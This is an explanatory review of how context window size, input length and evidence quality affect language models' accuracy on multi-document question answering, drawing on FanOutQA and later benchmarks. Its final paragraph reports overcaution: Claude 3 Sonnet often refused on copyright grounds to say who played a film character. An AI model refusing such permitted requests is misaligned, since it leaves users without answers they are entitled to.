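# Does accuracy on multi-document question answering follow context length and evidence quality in long-context language models?

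## Multi-document question answering and the settings in which it is tested

Multi-document question answering is the task of answering a question from several documents, usually because no single one holds the whole answer. People do this when they compare hotels or review a research literature. Researchers also use the task to test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Recent models accept very long inputs, so one obvious approach is to give the model every document along with the question. Published results seem to disagree about whether models that can take in more text answer better, and much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different quantities.

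### Tokens, windows, memory and retrieval

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, normally including its own reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the output.

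A model can also answer from what it learned in training, without any documents. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to a "working memory", separate from the training data.

When there are too many documents to supply in full, developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever selects passages from a collection and a language model, called the reader, answers from them. A gold passage is one that annotators have marked as containing the answer or a needed part of it. A distractor is a supplied passage that does not contain the answer. Recall at k is the share of questions, or of needed passages, that the top k retrieved passages cover. It measures only the retriever, so a system can have high recall and still answer badly if the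 reader uses the passages poorly.

Many of the harder tests use multi-hop questions, which require finding and combining two or more facts, often using the first to work out what to look for next. Most older multi-hop benchmarks use at most four hops.

### One question and its five articles

*FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,034 "fan-out" questions, which require finding a list of things and then looking up something about each. The questions average seven hops, and each had to draw on at least five Wikipedia articles. University students wrote the questions and broke each into sub-questions, each answerable from a single Wikipedia article.

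One question asks which four Ivy League universities have the lowest endowments and how many Nobel laureates each has. The decomposition starts with the article on the Ivy League, which identifies the four as Brown, Dartmouth, Cornell and Columbia. Each university's own article then gives its number of laureates. The full answer is Brown with 11, Dartmouth with 3, Cornell with 62 and Columbia with 103.

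An answerer without Columbia's article can still get three numbers right, but one working from scratch without the Ivy League article does not know which universities to look up and would have to check the endowments of all eight. The companion software package, *FanOutQA*, records such dependencies by listing which sub-questions need to be answered before each one. It also fixes every article to its version of November 20, 2023, so that the right answers do not change when Wikipedia is edited.

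Zhu and colleagues tried to ensure that each question needs several documents. They retrieved the 30 Wikipedia articles most similar to each question and dropped the question if any single article contained all the sub-answers. A model could still answer without the documents if it already knew the numbers.

### Closed-book, open-book, evidence-provided and gold-only

In the closed-book setting, the model gets only the question. It has to recall which four universities have the smallest endowments and how many laureates each has, so the setting tests parametric knowledge and provides a baseline for each model.

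The open-book setting also lets the model search Wikipedia over several rounds. The model has to work out that it must start with endowments, find the right article, run four more searches, pick a number out of each result and keep track of the original question. A wrong answer could come from searching badly, missing a relevant sentence or losing track of the question, and the final score does not distinguish between these errors.

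In the evidence-provided setting, the model receives the text of the articles in the decomposition, so it does not have to search for them. It still has to find the relevant sentences in long documents and combine them. The selection of articles itself makes the Ivy League question easier, because the set includes articles on only four universities, which reveals half the answer.

Models that were "provided" with the evidence for the same FanOutQA questions received very different amounts of it. The evidence for a question averages 172,000 tokens over 7 documents, or about 100,000 to 140,000 English words at Google's rate. Of the seven models in the 2024 study, only Claude 2.1, with a window of 200,000 tokens, could hold that much. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the articles into chunks of 1,024 characters, ranked the chunks with a keyword-based retriever, and gave each model as many as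 would fit. Llama 2 70B, with a window of 4,096 tokens, could hold at most about 2 percent of an average evidence set.

A gold-only setting, which many papers call the oracle setting, would supply only the passages needed for the answer. For the Ivy League question, that might mean five short passages totaling a few hundred tokens instead of five whole articles. FanOutQA has no such setting, and one can't be built directly from its annotations, which identify each page by number, version, title and link but don't mark the relevant sentences. If the gold passages are enough to answer the question, comparing gold-only scores with evidence-provided scores shows how much accuracy a model loses because of the surrounding text. They may not be enough, since benchmarks' "golden" documents vary in how much they contribute to an answer, as Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sufficient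 Context*.

### Two meanings of context length

"Context length" can mean the context window, which is a property of the model, or the input length, which is the number of tokens in a particular prompt. The window limits the input length, but a test can use prompts of any length up to that limit.

Accuracy can rise with the size of a model's context window and still fall with input length. If the evidence for a question is five articles totaling 172,000 tokens, a model with a small window receives only part of it, and Columbia's number may well be in the part that doesn't fit. A model with a larger window receives that number too, so it has a better chance of answering in full. But if the window already holds all five articles, adding fifty more on other subjects gives the model no useful information and far more text to search.

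Measurements on single models show accuracy falling as inputs get longer. In *PARSER* (2026), which compares methods for answering multi-hop questions over long inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without its reasoning mode scored 78.1 percent at the shortest input length and 62.5 percent at the longest. With maximum reasoning, its score fell only from 82.0 to 78.9 percent. Anthropic's documentation describes a general loss of accuracy and recall as token counts grow, which it calls "context rot".

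The size of the context window mattered more in 2024 than it does now, at least for questions of this size. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so an average FanOutQA evidence set fits easily. *CorpusQA* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind typically involve fewer than a dozen documents, which together often fit in a modern window. To exceed the window, researchers have to pool the evidence for many questions. *PEEK* (2026) did this with FanOutQA, producing sets of 38 to 87 articles with 0.9 to 2.1 million tokens per set, though any one question needs only a handful of pages.

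### What makes evidence good

Zhu and colleagues inferred that evidence quality matters from a difference between the open-book and evidence-provided settings, but they did not measure it. Testing that inference requires breaking "quality" into properties that can vary separately.

The simplest measure of evidence quality is whether the answer is present, which a program can check by searching the supplied text for the answer string. For a fan-out question, the answer may be only partly present, since the text may contain three of the four laureate counts but not the last. The check can also find a match in text that doesn't support the answer. Dartmouth's count is "3", for example, and almost any long article has a 3 in it somewhere.

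Joren and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which a context is sufficient if a reader could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text fails. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The answer does not have to be true, so a document with a plausible error can still be sufficient. On 115 examples that people had labelled for sufficiency, the string check matched the labels 81 percent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example, matched them 93 percent of the time.

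Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient, and they believe that knowledge from training explains most of this. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model got it from the documents.

Another factor is how much other text the input contains. If each of the five gold passages in the Ivy League example were 100 tokens long, together they would make up about 0.3 percent of an average-sized evidence set.

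Distractors also differ in how strongly they compete with the right passage. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, put a number on this. They gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{declines} \mid q, p)$$

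Here $q$ is the question and $p$ the passage. They count a passage as a weak distractor below 0.2 and a hard one above 0.8. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1 percent of questions correctly with only the gold passage, 80.1 percent with an added weak distractor and 75.2 percent with an added hard one. In the Ivy League example, a passage on Cornell's sports teams would probably do little harm, but a count of laureates who had only taught at Cornell could do a lot of harm.

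Finally, the sources may conflict. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) distinguish ambiguity, misinformation and noise. Ambiguity arises when a question has several valid answers, for example when it asks for Michael Jordan's birth year and the documents cover both the basketball player and the professor. They created misinformation by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved document with a wrong one. Noise is irrelevant or low-quality text, which overlaps with the distractors above and need not contradict anything. Their 500 test questions come with 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. The best response depends on the type of problem. A model should give both men's birth years in the ambiguous case, but should discard misinformation.

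These properties trade off in practice. Retrieving twenty passages instead of five makes the answer more likely to be present, but it also lengthens the input and adds more distractors, so any resulting change in accuracy is the net effect of all three.

### How an answer becomes a score

Suppose a model answers the Ivy League question with "Brown University 11, Dartmouth College 3, Cornell University 60, Columbia University 103". Only Cornell's number is wrong. If the four names and the four correct numbers are used as eight reference strings, the answer's scores on the common metrics are as follows.

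| Score | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loose string match | Share of reference strings that appear in the answer | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Strict string match | 1 if every reference string appears, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (share of the reference's words that are in the answer) | 11/12 = 0.92 |
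| Model-judged accuracy | 1 if a second language model finds the answer factually equivalent, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The same answer can score anywhere from 0 to 0.92 depending on the scoring rule, so scores from different papers are comparable only when they use the same rule. A metric's name can also be misleading. Amiraz and colleagues use a common variant of exact match that accepts any answer containing the reference, so "George Washington" counts as correct when the reference is "Washington".

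String matching can also accept a wrong answer. If the model had instead given 5 laureates for Dartmouth and got everything else right, the loose and strict formulas would both award full marks, because the missing "3" appears inside "103". String matching can also reject a correct answer, such as "two" where the reference has "2".

A judge model handles such variations better, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference. The judge gives no partial credit, so an answer that correctly covers only three of the four universities scores 0. This lowers even human scores. Volunteers with access to Wikipedia scored 45.2 percent with the GPT-4 judge and 84.7 percent when the researchers graded the same answers by hand.

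The claim under test is that the amount and quality of the information in a model's context affect how well it answers fan-out questions. Zhu and colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that accuracy tracked the size of the context window when models had documents to work from, but not when they answered from memory.

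## Comparisons across models with different context windows

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models that differed in age, size, training and maker as well as in context window. Any of the other differences could make accuracy appear to depend on context window size.

### FanOutQA's seven models

The benchmark began as 1,418 question sets from 379 students. Filtering left 1,034 questions, with 7,305 sub-questions and 4,121 Wikipedia articles. Zhu and colleagues published the answers to 310 questions for development and withheld the answers to the other 724 for testing.

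The comparison covers four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1) and three with downloadable weights (Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). Each model received article chunks of about 256 tokens. An average evidence set contains roughly 670 chunks, but Llama 2 had room for at most the 16 top-ranked ones and GPT-4 for about 32.

The table gives the model-judged accuracy of each model, in percent.

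| Model | Context window (tokens) | Closed-book | Open-book | Evidence-provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4,096 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8,096 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16,384 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,768 | 10.2 | – | 20.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32,768 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 128,000 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
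| Human volunteers | – | – | 45.2 | – |

Mistral 7B has no open-book score because it got stuck in endless loops when searching. The human figure comes from 14 volunteers who each answered ten questions with access to Wikipedia, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes per question. Claude 2.1 scored slightly higher than the volunteers when given the evidence, but the volunteers had to find the articles themselves. Hand grading nearly doubled the volunteers' score, and the models' answers were not graded by hand.

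Zhu and colleagues reported r², the share of variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to context window size accounts for. It was 0.558 in the open-book setting and 0.782 in the evidence-provided setting, and they found no correlation in the closed-book setting. They inferred that more information seems to help, since the correlation appeared only when models had documents, and that the quality of the information seems to matter too, since the correlation was stronger when the documents were the right ones.

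### Why searching often made answers worse

Four of the six models scored lower with access to Wikipedia (the open-book setting) than from memory when graded by loose string match, and three did when graded by GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell the most on both measures, with its GPT-4-graded accuracy dropping from 14.5 to 7.6 percent.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to models losing track of the question. Each retrieved document could take up half of a model's context window, so two long documents were enough to fill it. The articles in an average evidence set are about 25,000 tokens each. Mixtral could fit about 16,000 tokens from each of two articles, while GPT-4-turbo could fit about five whole articles and Claude 2.1 about eight. As the window filled, a model would often summarise the last passage it had retrieved instead of answering. On the Ivy League question, for example, it might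 write a paragraph about Columbia rather than list four universities with a number for each.

When a context window fills up, earlier findings may drop out along with the question. If Brown's number has dropped out, the model would have to recall it from training, even if the question is still in the window.

A larger window could thus help in the open-book setting just by keeping the question and the earlier results in context, even if the retrieved text were no better.

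### What seven models can show

Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives slightly higher figures than the paper reports. For model-judged accuracy, r² is 0.81 in the evidence-provided setting, 0.61 in the open-book setting and 0.00 in the closed-book setting. In the evidence-provided setting, r² varies somewhat with the metric, from 0.77 for strict string match to 0.89 for loose string match. If each doubling of the context window counts as an equal step, r² for model-judged accuracy in that setting falls from 0.81 to 0.70.

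A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on two models. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 have windows about four and six times the size of the next largest, and together they account for 72 percent of the squared spread in window size. Such points are called influential because moving or removing one can change the whole fitted line. The next table shows the effect on the evidence-provided r², again recalculated from the published scores.

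| Models included | r² with context window |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.81 |
| Without GPT-4-turbo | 0.77 |
| Without Claude 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Without either | 0.03 |

Among the five models with windows of 32,768 tokens or fewer, window size barely predicts accuracy. GPT-4 had the second-smallest window of the five but scored highest. One explanation is that none of the five could hold more than about a fifth of an average evidence set, so the differences in window size were too small to matter. Another is that GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 were better models for reasons other than window size. The seven scores fit both explanations.

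Seven models also leave a lot of room for chance. A standard approximation for the 95 percent interval around a correlation r, calculated from n models, is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The reported r² of 0.782 corresponds to an r of 0.88, and with seven models the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.98. In the open-book setting, r is 0.75 with six models, and the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.97, which includes zero. The lack of correlation in the closed-book setting is also uncertain, because an r of zero with seven models has an interval from −0.75 to 0.75. The formula treats the models as independent draws from a wider population, but three came from OpenAI and two from Mistral, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

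The inference about quality relies on the difference between r² values of 0.782 and 0.558, which could easily be chance with intervals this wide. Testing more models wouldn't fully fix the argument, because r² measures only how closely scores follow a line. If better evidence raised every model's accuracy by ten points, r² would stay the same.

All six models tested in both settings scored 5 to 25 points higher when given the evidence than when they had to search for it. This supports the claim about evidence quality more directly than the correlations do, although providing the evidence also removes the need to search.

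### General ability as a rival explanation

Developers usually improve many things about a model at once. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo. The newer model has a context window about sixteen times as large, but it also scored five points higher when answering from memory, where window size should hardly matter. If newer models tend to have larger windows and to be better at most things, window size will correlate with accuracy even on tests where it has no effect.

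Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination, close to a weighted average of all the tests, captured nearly 80 percent of this variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. Capabilities estimated this way predict a model's benchmark scores better than its training compute or number of parameters does, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

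The share of variance in scores that one factor explains depends on which models and tests the analysis includes. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 percent, though up to three factors pass the usual statistical test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, and it also finds a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a general knowledge test. General ability therefore strongly influences most scores but does not determine all of them.

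A rough calculation shows how much of the FanOutQA result it could explain. Suppose the context window has no effect of its own and is only a marker of ability. The correlation between window and score would then be the product of two others:

$$r_{\text{window, score}} = r_{\text{window, ability}} \times r_{\text{ability, score}}$$

If a single ability factor explains 75 percent of the variance, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.75, or 0.87. Ability alone could then produce the reported correlation of 0.88 only if its correlation with window size were slightly above 1, which is impossible. It could produce 0.39, the bottom of the interval, if that correlation were only 0.45, which is quite plausible. So ability alone is unlikely to explain the correlation if the reported value is accurate, but seven models are too few to establish that it is.

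Window size can act as a marker of a model's general capability. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compared eleven models with windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens on five tasks, including questions that require combining facts from several passages. It capped inputs at 128,000 tokens, counted by splitting the text at spaces, so that every input would fit in every model and a larger window could not supply more evidence. Still, the two models with 300,000-token windows averaged 0.40, against 0.51 for the seven with one million. The two with 10 million averaged 0.49, and neither placed higher than fifth. The models' ranking closely followed their ranking on a separate test of general capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

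FanOutQA's closed-book setting partly controls for differences in overall capability. If Claude 2.1 did best with documents because it was the most capable model overall, we would expect it to do well from memory too, but it came second to last. Subtracting each model's closed-book score from its evidence-provided score raises the r² with window size from 0.81 to 0.88, though this figure also depends on the two models with the largest windows.

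The control is only partial because a model can be much better at recalling facts than at reading long documents, or the reverse. Refusals also distort it. In the closed-book setting, GPT-4 declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, often because it lacked real-time data, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 10 percent and GPT-4-turbo 5 percent. GPT-4's score of 14.9 percent therefore reflects how often it declined to answer as well as how many facts it could recall.

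The control works fairly well for one pair of models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which come from the same company and have the same context window. Mixtral scored 8.1 points higher with the evidence provided and 8.4 points higher from memory, so its whole advantage with documents could come from being the stronger model.

### Capping every model at 4,096 tokens

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the open-book and evidence-provided runs with every model limited to 4,096 tokens, the window of Llama 2. The paper gives this test less attention than the correlations, but it is better because it compares each model with itself, which keeps training, general ability and age the same. The results below are model-judged accuracy in percent.

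| Model | Evidence-provided, own window | Evidence-provided, capped | Open-book, own window | Open-book, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 | 30.4 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.3 | 16.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.2 | 13.4 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.3 | 22.9 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.3 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 47.0 | 18.9 | 21.8 | 14.0 |

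(The paper also lists ROUGE and BLEURT scores, which measure similarity of wording. For the capped evidence-provided run, those columns mostly repeat values from the uncapped open-book run, so only the string-match and judge scores are usable.)

In the evidence-provided setting, all six models with larger windows lost accuracy under the cap. The cap didn't change Llama 2's window, and its accuracy moved by only 0.2 points, so differences between runs can't explain the other models' losses of 5 to 28 points. Claude 2.1 lost the most. It beat Mixtral by nearly 19 points without the cap but fell four points behind when their windows were equal, so its lead had come entirely from the extra text it could read.

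GPT-4-turbo led GPT-4 by 10.9 points when both models used their full windows and by 6.6 points when both were limited to 4,096 tokens. About 60 percent of the gap remained with equal windows, which suggests that much of it came from something other than window size.

Under the cap, the r² between accuracy and the models' original context windows drops to about 0.18. If general ability alone explained the correlation, most of it would have remained, so the drop suggests that the text itself affects accuracy. With only seven models, the new r² is as uncertain as the old one, and the accuracy losses of individual models are stronger evidence.

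The losses don't closely follow window size. GPT-4 lost 12 points when its window was roughly halved, while Mixtral lost only 5.4 when its window was cut by seven-eighths. This may be because GPT-4 declines to answer more often when some of the information is missing, as it did in the closed-book setting.

The results under the 4,096-token cap also support the claim about evidence quality, because a small amount of text from the right articles helped models more than using the same capacity to search. All six models that took both tests did better with the evidence provided, averaging 19.6 percent against 11.8 percent when they had to search. All seven models given evidence also beat their own closed-book scores, by 1.7 to 7.9 points, even though the cap left room for only about 2 percent of an average evidence set. Five of the six models that searched under the cap did worse than they had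 from memory.

The comparison still does not separate the effect of text quality from that of task difficulty, because a model that searches has to plan several rounds and keep its earlier findings in the same small context window. To isolate the effect of quality, researchers could give the model better and worse passages in the same format and at the same length, with no searching.

When the cap on Claude 2.1's input rose from 4,096 tokens to 200,000, the added text came from articles that held parts of the answer. The gain shows that including more of the relevant articles helped, but it isn't evidence that a longer input helps when the added text is irrelevant.

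### From a group of models to one model or one question

A correlation across models compares averages, so it isn't a sound basis for deciding how many documents to send to a particular model. Models with larger context windows can be more accurate than models with smaller ones, even if a given model becomes less accurate as its input gets longer. Inferring what happens within one model from the pattern across models is an ecological fallacy.

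A larger context window may not help with a particular question. If the needed sentences all appear in the first sixteen chunks of the ranking, the additional chunks add nothing useful, but if Columbia's number is in chunk 300, a small window will not include it. Claude 2.1's gain of 28 points over its capped score is a net figure, so the model may have answered some questions correctly with the short input but incorrectly with the long one.

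### When the documents fit in most windows

Context windows have grown quickly since the FanOutQA study, whose seven models had a median window of 32,768 tokens. The median was one million among the eleven models that Mai and Attia tested in 2025. Some models with downloadable weights have since been released with windows that large. For example, the newsletter *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* lists Kimi K3 as accepting up to one million tokens.

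Tests with longer documents show how models perform within and beyond their context windows. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels with a median length of 228,000 tokens. Each question concerns one book, so this is not multi-document question answering, but many questions require combining details from different parts of the book. The dataset excludes any question that one of four strong models could answer without the text. Without the text, the tested models scored between 3.8 and 11.7 percent on the remaining questions, so memory of the novels explains little of the results that follow.

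Du and colleagues tested twelve models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of sixteen entries. In the long-context test, a model received the whole novel, and a novel that did not fit in the context window counted as a failure. In the agentic retrieval test, the model could search the book up to eight times, and each search returned three 512-token chunks. The table shows average accuracy in percent for each window size, calculated from the published scores.

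| Context window | Entries | Whole novel, all books | Whole novel, only books that fit | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 2 | 0.0 | – | 48.4 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 8.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| 200,000 | 6 | 12.7 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |

When failures are scored as zero, accuracy correlates strongly with window size (r² = 0.96 across the sixteen entries). Most of this correlation comes from the scoring, since a model with a 32,000-token window can't score above zero if the books don't fit. With agentic retrieval, r² is 0.00. Eight searches return at most about 12,300 tokens, which fit easily in every model's window, and models with 200,000-token windows did better on average than those with million-token windows.

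The column for books that fit is harder to interpret. Its r² is about 0.20 across fourteen entries, but models with smaller windows answered questions about shorter books, which are probably easier. Du and colleagues warn against comparing different models on these scores for that reason. Comparing models with the same window avoids this problem. All five models with million-token windows answered questions about the same books, yet their scores differed by up to 30 points, from 49.6 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 79.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

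SagaScale also shows that the pattern in accuracy across models can differ from the pattern within one model. GPT-4.1's million-token window let it score far higher than models whose windows were too small for most of the books, but its accuracy fell as the books got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed steady.

Results are similar for shorter inputs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, reported scores from 14.0 to 69.3 percent on its long-context reasoning benchmark, which includes comparisons across several company reports. It noted that GPT-4.1, with a window of one million tokens, could outperform reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. But the documents range from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues list an R1 version with a window of 128,000. The larger window therefore gave GPT-4.1 no extra evidence, though R1 may have had less space left for its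 reasoning. Kimi K3, whose window is the same size as GPT-4.1's, leads Artificial Analysis' revised benchmark, *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7 percent.

The most recent comparison, *WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses even longer documents. It has 481 questions about 214 incident reports and little-known literary works, some longer than a million tokens. Each question depends on clues scattered through one document. One requires comparing two episodes in a novel of about 950,000 tokens, the first near 9 percent of the way through and the other near 80 percent. Three judge models graded the answers against a list of required facts and relations, with partial credit.

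Of the eighteen models, twelve scored between 60.4 and 75.3 percent and six between 28.9 and 42.1 percent. Window limits could explain part of the gap. MiniMax-M2.7, which came last, scored zero on the 950,000-token novel because the text exceeded its window. If the same rule applied to every question, a model limited to 256,000 tokens could score at most 43.7 percent, because only 210 of the 481 questions would fit with their full documents. All six models in the lower group scored below that. However, Chen and colleagues do not list the models' windows, and GPT-5.1 doesn't fit the explanation well. It scored 42.1 percent overall but 45.7 percent on the 950,000-token novel, so it must have received at least a good part of the text.

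Among the models in the upper group whose context windows are known, accuracy varies widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both have windows of one million tokens and scored 61.4 and 60.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 75.3 percent, and it scored 96.7 percent on the 950,000-token novel that was too long for MiniMax. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 could have received nearly all of the same documents, since only three of the 481 questions involve one longer than a million tokens. Rank no longer follows window size among these models, although a model still loses every question whose document doesn't fit in its window.

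Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in individual scores was associated with each factor. The model accounted for 18.9 percent. Document length accounted for 13.0 percent on its own, but only 3.2 percent once the analysis included the model, the type of reasoning and other features of the question. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Average scores also differed by type of reasoning. On average, models earned 70 percent of the credit when they had to find something that met several scattered conditions, and 49 percent when they had to work out what would have happened if events had gone differently.

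## Retrieval systems observed as more documents are added

The test with the 4,096-token cap compared only two input lengths for each FanOutQA model. Studies of retrieval-augmented generation compare more. Researchers keep the same reader and retriever, give the reader the top k passages for each question, and repeat the test with larger values of k. As in the capped test, each reader is compared only with itself, so differences between models can't explain a change in accuracy.

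As k, the number of retrieved documents, increases, the answer is more likely to be included, but the input also gets longer and contains more distractors. These distractors tend to resemble the question because the retriever selects documents for that resemblance.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the retriever found the answer

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of two accuracies, one for questions whose answer is among the retrieved passages and one for the rest:

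$$\text{accuracy}(k) = R_k \times p_k + (1 - R_k) \times q_k$$

Here $R_k$ is recall at k, the share of questions whose answer appears in the top k passages. Accuracy is $p_k$ when the answer is present and $q_k$ when it is absent. Usually $q_k$ is above zero, because models can answer from memory or guess correctly.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|
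| Recall | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy when the answer is present | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy when the answer is absent | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.685 | 0.668 |

Recall rises by 20 points, yet accuracy falls by 1.7. If the reader had handled the larger set as well as the smaller one, accuracy would have risen to 0.795. The change in accuracy has three parts, with primes marking the values at the larger k:

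$$\Delta = (R' - R)(p' - q') + R(p' - p) + (1 - R)(q' - q)$$

In the example, the newly found answers raise accuracy by 0.104. Accuracy falls by 0.091 because the model reads the documents less well when they contain the answer, and by another 0.030 because it answers less well when they don't.

The accuracy $p$ can also fall even if the added documents don't distract the reader. A question whose answer first appears at rank 40 is probably harder than one whose answer appears at rank 2, and these harder questions enter the average as k grows. Overall accuracy covers the same questions at every k, so it falls only if the reader gets some questions wrong that it got right with fewer documents.

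A curve of accuracy against k shows whether retrieving more passages helps with a given reader, retriever and collection. It doesn't identify the cause of a drop, which could be the length of the input, competing passages or the answer's position among them.

For a fan-out question, $R_k$ should count only questions for which the retriever found every needed passage, which is much harder than finding one. If a retriever finds each of the five Ivy League articles with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all five only 59 percent of the time.

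### Curves from 2023 and 2024

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), better known for showing that a passage's position in the input affects accuracy, also tested how accuracy changes as more retrieved passages are added. It used questions from Google searches and passages from Wikipedia. Going from 20 to 50 passages raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, although the retriever's recall was still rising.

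In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, along with Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same kind of question. With e5, a neural retriever that compares meanings, accuracy rose at first as more documents were added, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, which matches keywords, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly. By the usual measure, e5 was the better retriever, with a recall at 40 of 0.90 against 0.73 for BM25.

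Jin and colleagues plotted accuracy against recall for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy was lower than recall at every k, which they took as a sign that irrelevant passages mislead the model. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because models also make mistakes when given only the gold passage. The downward turn in accuracy is stronger evidence, since recall can't fall as k rises.

In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models between 2,000 and about 125,000 tokens of retrieved text. The models answered questions about Databricks software, questions about financial reports and questions taken from Google searches, and a judge model graded the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

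| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.2 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.8 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.2 | 66.8 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.5 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

Every model scored higher with 4,000 tokens than with 2,000, but their results diverged after that. Llama 3 70B is best left out of the comparison because the paper reports scores for it at 125,000 tokens but lists its window as 8,000. Each of the other 19 models scored lower at its longest input than at its best one, and 13 of them peaked at 32,000 tokens or fewer. With 823 questions in all, each score has a sampling error of roughly three or four points, so some of the drops are too small to mean much.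 GPT-4o lost only 0.2 points from its peak, while Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 40.

Missing passages can't explain the large drops in accuracy. Between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.92 on the financial questions and from 0.96 to 0.99 on the software questions. On the Google questions, recall had already reached 1.0 at 8,000 tokens, so the text added after that was unnecessary. Llama 3.1 405B still lost almost 20 points over the same range.

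Leng and colleagues also examined the wrong answers on the Google questions, and many weren't reading errors. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused on copyright grounds, even when asked only who had played a character in a film. DBRX, a model from Databricks, ignored the instruction and summarised the passages. Mixtral repeated a single Chinese character. A developer would count all of these as failures, but they are different from picking the wrong name out of a crowded context.

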